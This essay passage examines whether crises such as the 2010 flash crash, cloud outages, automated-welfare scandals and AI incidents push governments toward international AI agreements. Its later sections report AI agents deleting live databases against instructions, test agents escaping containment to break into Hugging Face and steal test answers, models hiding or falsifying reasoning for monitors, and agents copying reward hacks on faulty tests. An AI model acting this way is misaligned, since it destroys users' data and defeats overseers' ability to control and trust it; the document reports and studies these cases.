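The regulators acted before they had a full explanation of the crash. Their staff published a preliminary report twelve days after it, according to an SEC statement (2010). FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reports that the SEC received 26 comments on its proposed remedy, most of them broadly supportive. On 10 June the agency approved a rule that stops trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moves 10% within five minutes. In September it extended the rule to about a thousand companies and some funds. The full report came out on 1 October.

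They could act this early because a pause helps whatever the cause of the fall, as the five-second halt in Chicago had just demonstrated.

A more refined system took two years. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved price limits for individual shares and revised the older market-wide halts, which had not been triggered on 6 May. The planned start was February 2013, according to Nazareth (2012) in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*. The limits stop exchanges from trading a share too far from its price over the previous five minutes. They are set at 5% for shares in the main indexes and 10% for most others, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. If no trade can take place within the limits for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*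 explains that the limits were meant to avoid a problem with the original pauses, which a single mistaken trade could set off.

These look like good rules. They limit how fast and how far prices can move, and don't specify how much of the trading people should do themselves. Officials concluded that automated markets needed better safeguards. That may well have been right, but someone worried about disempowerment would hope for a different conclusion.

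Other governments responded. In November 2010 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, for recommendations on the risks of new trading technology, which it published in 2011. The European Union passed controls on algorithmic trading in 2014. But no treaty followed, and no international body gained the power to halt trading across borders or require countries to report such events.

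One likely reason is that the United States could solve most of the problem alone. An exchange can halt its own trading whatever other exchanges do, so American regulators had little to gain from a long negotiation. Most of the damage was also undone by evening, so few foreign governments faced angry citizens. Regulators were also still busy writing the rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis.

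A crash caused by AI might be harder for one country to fix alone. If banks in thirty countries relied on a model from the same American or Chinese developer, pausing trading in London would not change the model.

### Official warnings about AI traders

Financial authorities have been worrying that AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could cause a similar crash. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules that varied from firm to firm, but AI agents may come from a handful of developers, read the same news and draw the same conclusion at the same time.

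The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system for the G20, first gave national supervisors indicators they could choose from to track how firms use AI, as A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors* describes. In June 2026 it proposed twelve practices for firms. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's concern that reliance on a few providers, and on shared models and data, could make institutions behave alike and worsen a downturn. The law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026), notes that the FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard, though supervisors may eventually judge firms against them.

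That August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). Tobias Adrian, the International Monetary Fund's departing financial counsellor, warned in July of herd behaviour and flash crashes, according to the German news item *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026).

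The Bank of England has gone into the most detail. Its Financial Policy Committee said in the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a central bankers' forum in June that existing frameworks weren't built for autonomous agents. She added that keeping a human in the loop for every action "is unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that committee member Jonathan Hall warned in November that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers.

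These warnings overlap, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Bailey runs the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, and the Bank helped draft the FSB's practices. None of the warnings is based on a crash that AI agents caused. Allmind AI, a financial news aggregator, quotes the FSB as finding "little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations were affecting markets much.

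Experiments may help, and in June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced one with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare the models with simple rule-based traders, look for what makes the models act alike, test whether they amplify stress, and try out ways of changing their behaviour. The project was still under way when the officials gave their warnings, so they had no figures from it.

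Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, ran a classic laboratory test of herding on language models. The models followed the crowd less than human subjects had, and relied more on their own information. But they herded when their instructions steered them toward maximising profit, as a bank's instructions presumably would. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein at Wharton warn of a different danger, that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy simply because prices are rising, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

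How soon any of this could cause a crash depends on what firms let their agents do. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published survey results in October 2026, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
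| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. Human traders agree. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in thinking so, but they also know the job. The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it doesn't distinguish managers who think about each recommendation from those who approve nearly all of them unread.

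The Bank has also explored "kill switches" that would stop AI trading in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Such a switch gives people control only if the market can function without the AI agents. In 2010 a five-second stop was enough because the same computers came back afterwards and started buying. If a regulator had to switch off most of the buyers for a week, people would have to replace them. When people filled in for a few minutes in 2010, they could follow only some of the shares.

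### Outages among shared suppliers

A software failure unrelated to AI showed how many organisations now depend on one supplier. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The crashes hit airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

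Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. In 2024, an insurance firm estimated the same amount for the largest American companies alone, so the worldwide cost was probably higher.

A corrected update didn't help computers that couldn't start, so someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file. Firms with enough technicians recovered within a day or so, while Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The software spread the fault in minutes, but the length of the disruption depended on how many people were available to repair the machines.

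Three large cloud outages followed in late 2025. The longest began in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia on 20 October and disrupted shops, games, messaging apps and some British banks for about 15 hours. Amazon traced the outage to a program that maintained the list of addresses that other computers used to find a database service. Several copies of the program ran at once, so that the others could maintain the list if one failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no address. The automated system could not repair this, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

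A mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud nine days later. On 18 November, the network company Cloudflare changed a database setting, which doubled the size of a file its software used to recognise bots. The software couldn't handle the larger file, and many websites became unreachable. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

In all of these cases, a small mistake reached a huge number of users before anyone could stop it, and skilled people then fixed it. The fixes are a mildly encouraging sign for human control, but the small number of suppliers is worrying. Three cloud providers supply 73% of the AI infrastructure that financial firms use, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning*.

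A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, which brings them under the supervision of financial regulators. Yet in April 2026, after the CrowdStrike failure and the cloud outages, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes her, along with a minister who expected the first designations that year. The delay suggests that a shock and a ready solution may not be enough to make a government act, since Britain had been through several shocks and could have used its existing law without anyone else's permission.

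### Accidents caused by AI agents

AI agents have caused outages, mostly small ones. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the live database of the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours that December, after engineers let it make changes. Amazon blamed the permissions an engineer had given the agent.

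In April 2026 an agent from the coding tool Cursor wiped the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). The agent had found an access key in the code while working on a routine task, and it deleted the backups too (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). In July another agent mistook a live database for a test copy, and the backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

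In each of these cases, someone gave an agent more access than the task needed, and the agent took seconds to do something that a cautious employee would have asked about first.

There are many recorded failures involving AI. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells products to prevent such damage. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI-written code. The figure doesn't show whether AI has made outages more frequent, since human programmers cause them too.

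As potential focusing events, these accidents are much more like car crashes than air crashes, since they happen often and each affects a single company. Firms can also remedy them easily by restricting what their agents may delete and storing backups where the agents can't reach them. This fits Christiano's prediction so far, though a few years of small accidents can't show whether the fixes will also prevent medium-sized failures.

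### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent security scare involving PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites, could have been far larger. A small team maintains PHP, which for more than a decade had contained two flaws that could let a stranger take over a server without logging in. Researchers noticed the flaws in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks and warned the PHP Foundation.

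PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Website operators around the world rushed to install the fixes (Kerner, *PHP2Shell explained*, 2026). Some major sites temporarily limited access. Many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked.

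Accounts of the damage differ. Ferreira (2026) describes the attack as ravaging servers in the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, while Whittaker judges that people largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Whittaker's account seems more plausible because the flaws threatened to take down large parts of the internet but did not. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out, but attackers can target many servers and get into very few.

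Some danger remained because many servers run old versions of PHP. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that researchers had disclosed another bug that would not get an emergency fix.

This counts as a near miss under Birkland's definition, but it is only loosely connected with gradual disempowerment. Human programmers introduced the flaws, and human administrators installed most of the fixes. AI turned a bug that experts had considered harmless into a threat to most of the web. An inquiry would lead to more money for maintainers and faster patching, which are both worthwhile, but it probably wouldn't raise the question of how much people should leave to machines.

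### Quick repairs and short openings

The larger failures all ended quickly, and in each case the remedy was technical.

| Event | How long the main disruption lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | about half an hour | a five-second automatic halt, then returning buyers |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | hours to days | technicians repairing computers by hand |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | about 15 hours | engineers restoring a missing address |
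| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about three hours | engineers replacing a faulty file |
| PHP, October 2026 | temporary limits on access at some sites | emergency fixes |

This suggests the hypothesis that a fast recovery and a ready technical fix shrink the opening for international action. Journalists leave the story when the service comes back. A minister who can point to a patch can say what the government will do, and anyone who then proposes a treaty seems to be overreacting. The *Exxon Valdez* spill had neither a fast recovery nor a ready fix, and the oil kept spreading along the coast for weeks.

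These cases can't test the hypothesis on their own because they all ended quickly. They also killed few people, if any, which could explain the lack of treaties just as well. A fair test would also include crises that lasted for months and short ones that led to agreements. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, lasted thirteen days, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

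That counterexample suggests that speed may matter less than whether a country can fix the problem alone. The SEC could pause American trading without another country's consent, but neither superpower could make itself safe from nuclear war by adjusting only its own equipment. On this view, an AI shock would be more useful to diplomats if it exposed a fault in something that several countries shared and none could repair without the others.

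Gradual disempowerment might also make repairs slower. Amazon's engineers could restore the missing address because they still understood the system. If companies stop employing people like them, outages could become rarer but much longer, as with the electricity network whose staff had forgotten how to schedule by hand. An outage of several weeks would hold attention far better than one of 15 hours, but by then governments would have fewer people who knew what to ask for.

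## Exposed misconduct and alarming disclosures

An unfair system that works as its designers intended can run for decades before most people hear of it, whereas users notice a failed payment system within minutes. The shock comes when somebody finds out about the unfairness. Court cases, newspaper investigations, parliamentary inquiries and a television drama have all turned old harms of this kind into political crises.

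### Three scandals over automated administration

The best-documented cases come from Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and none involved advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic, and the British Post Office's Horizon was accounting software. The Dutch tax office did use a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims to check, but harsh rules and the officials who applied them caused most of the harm. The cases are relevant because officials, and sometimes judges, trusted an automated system's output over the word of the people accused, who had little chance of proving it wrong.

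Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was A$26,000, so the system assumed they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had correctly reported earning nothing. The government then demanded money back unless the person could disprove the debt, often with years-old payslips. InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt not legally cleared before launch* (2022) reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

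Some officials had doubts before the robodebt scheme began. In 2014, an assistant director objected that nobody had tested the proposal with legal or outside experts (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). That November, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging income in this way did not comply with the legislation. According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the later inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to the department developing the scheme.

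Journalists were reporting false debts from the Robodebt scheme by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the checks that might have stopped it, including government lawyers, an appeals tribunal and the ombudsman. The tribunal had ruled against many of the debts, but it did not publish those rulings and the government did not appeal against them, so each ruling helped one person and the scheme continued. In 2019 a university student challenged the scheme in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid office. That challenge and a second one succeeded late in the year. In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

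The Dutch scandal lasted longer, from 2004 to 2019. The tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and made them repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) adds that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Parents could not appeal or apply for debt relief (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The self-learning model that the tax office adopted in 2013 took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen.

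The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of several hundred families in 2017, and journalists made the affair widely known the next year. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) in December of that year, and the whole cabinet resigned within a month. The government promised each family at least €30,000. Many were still waiting for proper redress in 2024. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays the opposite complaint from the newspaper NRC, that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 people who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials.

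In Britain, the Post Office began installing Horizon software in its branches in 1999. When the software showed money missing, the subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up the difference or face prosecution. Courts convicted more than 900 of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, was complaining about Horizon by 2000. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

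Most of the convictions still stood on 1 January 2024, when the broadcaster ITV began showing a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. Nine days later the prime minister promised a law to overturn them, and Parliament passed it in May. The drama added few facts to those in the 2019 judgment, but it made millions of people care at the same time, much as Rock Hudson's death had done for AIDS. It probably worked so quickly because the court had already settled the main facts, so the government couldn't dispute them.

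| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 2015 | 2004 | about 1999 |
| Early warnings | 2014, from officials and lawyers | 2017 or before | 2000, from subpostmasters |
| Public break | November 2019, in court | 2018, in the press | January 2024, on television |
| First broad remedy | November 2020 | December 2020 | May 2024 |
| Harm to public break | about 4 years | about 14 years | about 24 years |
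| Public break to remedy | 1 year | 2 to 3 years | under 5 months |

Governments in the table seem to act fairly fast after a scandal breaks, partly because of which date counts as the break. The remedy took about four years for Robodebt, counting from the first newspaper reports, and more than four for Horizon, counting from the 2019 judgment. A safer reading is that press coverage could leave a government unmoved for years, until something else, such as a defeat in court or a very popular television programme, made its position untenable. The table also omits any similar scandals that nobody has exposed yet, which could have longer lags.

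AI administration would probably make fewer mistakes than the systems in these cases, and so leave fewer people with a reason to fight it. The subpostmasters knew they hadn't stolen anything, and the Australian student knew the debt was wrong, so they had good reason to keep fighting. Bates fought for more than twenty years. In the imaginary ministry where officials approve 998 of every thousand AI recommendations unread, nearly all the recommendations might be right. Claimants would have lost the chance to have a person consider their case, but few would have reason to sue.

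The remedies were also entirely national. Each government was responsible for its own tax office, benefits agency or post office, so it had nothing to negotiate with other governments.

### Grok and the parallel response

A scandal over AI images crossed borders in early 2026. Users of the social network X found that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, undress the person in it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is an estimate by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and it is debatable whether all the images meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Australia's online safety regulator said that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the threshold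 in Australian law. Still, nobody seriously disputed that Grok had made sexualised images of a very large number of people without their consent.

Governments reacted quickly. The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) carries a Reuters list of what each had done by 4 February, which gives most of these dates:

- On 2 January, India's IT ministry told X to take the images down and report back within 72 hours.
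- On 10 and 11 January, Indonesia and then Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, as Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, reported.
- On 12 January, the British media regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January, California demanded answers from xAI. The company announced the same day that it had restricted image editing.
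- On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation.
- On 3 February, French investigators searched X's Paris office, and Britain's privacy regulator began its own inquiry.

Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images, Canada widened an existing investigation, and Japan, Australia and the Philippines also acted. Malaysia restored access before the end of January, after X added safeguards.

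These governments acted in parallel, each under its own law. Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal* mentions reports that Britain had discussed a coordinated response with its allies, but the measures on the Reuters list are all separate. The closest thing to joint action was a statement that 61 data protection authorities signed on 23 February. It reminded companies that existing privacy law covers AI-generated images, but imposed no new obligations. The headline of Tech Policy Press' *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes* slightly overstates the statement's reach, because not every signatory represents a country. The group that coordinated it included regulators from Guernsey and Hong Kong, and EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy* records that the European Union's own data protection board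 also signed.

There was little need for a treaty because xAI could change its product country by country. It said it would stop users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", and it identified those users by location. Each government could therefore get most of what it wanted for users in its own territory. But a person in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in Malaysia and send it there. Governments could only have closed that gap together, but it was apparently not enough to bring them to a negotiation.

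The European Union's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal. According to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, the Irish MEP Michael McNamara led the effort while steering a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The Commission had proposed that package in November 2025 for other reasons. McNamara therefore already had a bill in progress that he could use to respond to the scandal, which is very close to Kingdon's account of how windows work. The day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites' operators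 had known for months that the ban was coming.

Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another law. Its Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year and reduce them. X had published three of these risk assessments, and none mentioned Grok. One acknowledged that people try hard to spread child abuse material but still classed it as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation was still unfinished in December.

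Grok's images had little to do with people losing influence to AI, since users asked for them and a company chose not to prevent it. The risk reports are more relevant because the EU had relied on a company to describe the dangers of its own systems, and the company had left one out. An inquiry into that omission could have led to independent checks on many AI systems, whereas the ban covers only sexual images and child abuse material.

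### A dangerous capability and a real break-in

Some disclosures are alarming because of what an AI system could do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. In June it publicly released a model of the same class with added safeguards.

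Outsiders had to rely heavily on Anthropic's own account of the danger. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Central bankers became more vocal about frontier models that summer, and Andrew Bailey's warning to G20 finance ministers came in August. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Mythos, because the Bank of England's committee had already said in March, before the announcement, that the risks from AI were likely to increase.

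An incident in July had a clearer effect. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that the attackers were its own agents, built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more powerful unreleased one. The company had been testing them internally. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test.

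The models were not supposed to reach the internet. In an oversight letter to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar's office attributed their escape to a configuration mistake and a security flaw that a model exploited. No law required anyone to report such an incident, as the title of Arnold and Llerena's article indicates, so the public might have learned much less if the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

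American legislators responded within days. On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A bipartisan group of six proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Casar also called for international cooperation in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

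A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. The chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. That disagreement would matter even more in an international negotiation, because China would take part.

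The incident was unusually well suited to be a focusing event because it was sudden, it had a named victim, and the developer confirmed that AI had done it. It also showed people losing control of an AI system, though only briefly and because of a mistake in a test. Yet the visible results in the first ten weeks were bills, letters, a lawsuit and a hearing. Members of Congress can introduce bills quickly, and most bills never become law.

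### Fears inside the laboratories

In November the news site Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests, including some that had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

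Some of the sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back.

This is stronger evidence than the word of a single disgruntled employee, because so many people spoke and neither company's reply denied the central claim. But the sources were anonymous, and outsiders have no way to test the models, so a sceptical minister could reasonably ask for documents. The officials who raised concerns about Robodebt in 2014 were right, but establishing what they had said and who had ignored them took a royal commission with the power to demand records.

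The report reached people who don't normally follow AI when the celebrity news site TMZ covered it the same day in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026). By early December, less than two weeks had passed, too little time to tell whether governments would act on it.

Later disclosures would become rarer and more important if companies kept their best models for internal use, which is one of the options under debate. Journalists, academics and ordinary users could no longer discover those models' faults by trying them. Outsiders would depend on what the companies chose to publish, what staff were willing to leak, and accidents that reached computers outside the company, as the one at Hugging Face did.

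### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers can also expose a problem before it causes any known harm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents that work together learn reward hacking from one another, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

Each agent in the study received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong. A problem of this kind might require a program that counts the vowels in a word, but include a test that expects 4 for "banana". Correct code returns 3 and fails. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test. A cheating agent might add a line that returned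 4 for "banana".

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent, and wrote down the predictions and methods in advance. Agents in teams could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. The main results depended heavily on what was in that record:

| What the agent had to go on | Share that cheated |
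|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last row may be the most worrying. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw them learned how to cheat and did so. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it arrived before the system accepted the cheat. Among agents who received the warning, 20% cheated when the record carried no label, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

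Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

These percentages may not apply to real companies. The experimenter planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Models also differ a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The finding that one bad example can spread widely seems fairly solid for the models Vaid tested, but how often this happens in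 ordinary work is unknown.

If agents often copy one another in this way, they could all fail together, as banks that share a model can, even if they began with separate mistakes. Suppose a payments company has 500 agents maintaining its software, and one of them finds a way to pass a faulty security test. The others copy it, and managers welcome the higher pass rate. A year later, an auditor or a thief discovers that hundreds of programs are insecure in the same way. That discovery could become a public event, but the paper alone probably won't, because it reports a danger seen in a laboratory and nobody outside has lost any money.

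### Whether a disclosure needs victims

Grok drew the fastest and most far-reaching response from governments, and it had by far the most victims. They were easy to sympathise with, and one was Sweden's deputy prime minister. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company and led to proposals. Mythos, the Axios report and Vaid's experiments harmed nobody directly, and it is hard to identify a law that resulted from any of them.

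That pattern suggests victims matter, but Grok also fell under existing laws on obscenity, privacy and online safety, which regulators had staff to enforce. Few regulators had comparable powers over a model that a company had trained but not released. Governments might have acted just as quickly on Mythos if an agency had had a duty to inspect it. Victims are also not enough by themselves, as the subpostmasters' case shows.

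At least one famous disclosure led governments to act even though it had no obvious victims. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, few of whom could show they had been harmed. Congress ended that programme two years later. The leaks also led to reports that the agency had spied on the communications of Germany's chancellor and Brazil's president. Germany and Brazil proposed a non-binding resolution on digital privacy, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted that December, within seven months of the first story.

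The Snowden leaks had two advantages over the Axios report. They included documents, which officials could not easily dismiss, and they showed heads of government that they were targets themselves. A disclosure about gradual disempowerment could conceivably have both. Suppose leaked records showed that trade negotiators from twelve countries had been taking their positions from the same AI model, and that none of their ministers knew. No citizen would have lost a job or a benefit because of it, but all twelve governments would want to know who else had been advising the other side, and none could find out alone.

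## What makes a shock hold public and political attention

American police kill more than a thousand people a year, and almost none of those deaths becomes a national story. George Floyd's did in 2020, and 29 states then enacted at least some policing reforms. To find out why one death had this effect when so many others did not, the political scientist Amber Boydstun and three colleagues compared pairs of similar events, only one of which had set off a "media storm", a surge of coverage that lasts at least a week. They found, according to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, that a storm needs a dramatic event, a political climate in which the event fits existing debates, and enough room in the news.

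One pair was the young activists Greta Thunberg and Mari Copeny. Thunberg appeared in 144 news stories in her busiest week of 2019. Copeny, who at age eight wrote to President Obama about the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, appeared in seven in her busiest week of 2016. Yet by the university's account, Copeny's letter led to $170 million in federal money. Modest attention can evidently be enough when one government can fix the problem with money. An agreement between governments probably needs more, because several leaders have to care about the same problem at the same time.

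Boydstun thinks events since January 2025 have come so fast that hardly any news story has room to grow. When federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the coverage amounted to a media storm, but news outlets soon moved on. Even a serious AI failure might get very little notice if it happened in the first week of a war.

### What strengthens an event

DeLeo and colleagues list four conditions that make an event more powerful. The first is suddenness, especially if officials can say nobody saw the event coming, because this makes a failure look like bad luck. The second is severe or widespread harm. The third is framing, since how people describe a problem narrows the solutions they consider. The fourth is institutional and covers which agency is responsible, what laws already apply, and whether the problem belongs to one policy area or several.

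The response to a bank failure could depend on how people explain it. If they blame a faulty AI model, they will ask for better testing of models, but if they blame the lack of anyone left who could run the bank by hand, they might ask for rules about staff and training. Political attention is harder to hold on gradual disempowerment because it spans employment, finance, defence, education and the media, and no single ministry or parliamentary committee would have to answer for it.

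*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, draws further conditions from Birkland's work. It helps if the public is already interested, if the causes and harms are clear, and if organised groups are ready to act. But organised groups can also offset one another's influence. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change policy, partly because each side promotes its own account of the problem.

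More severe shocks may not always lead to more action. In Galanis's (2026) economic model, a climate disaster makes people more worried about the climate but also destroys some of what the country could have spent on cutting emissions. Beyond a certain severity, the second effect outweighs the first, and policy slows down even though the public wants more of it. Moderate disasters therefore do the most to speed up policy in the model. This is only a model, and an AI agreement might cost much less than rebuilding an energy system. Still, a government that had just lost its payment system would have little time for anything except restoring it.

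### One shock or several

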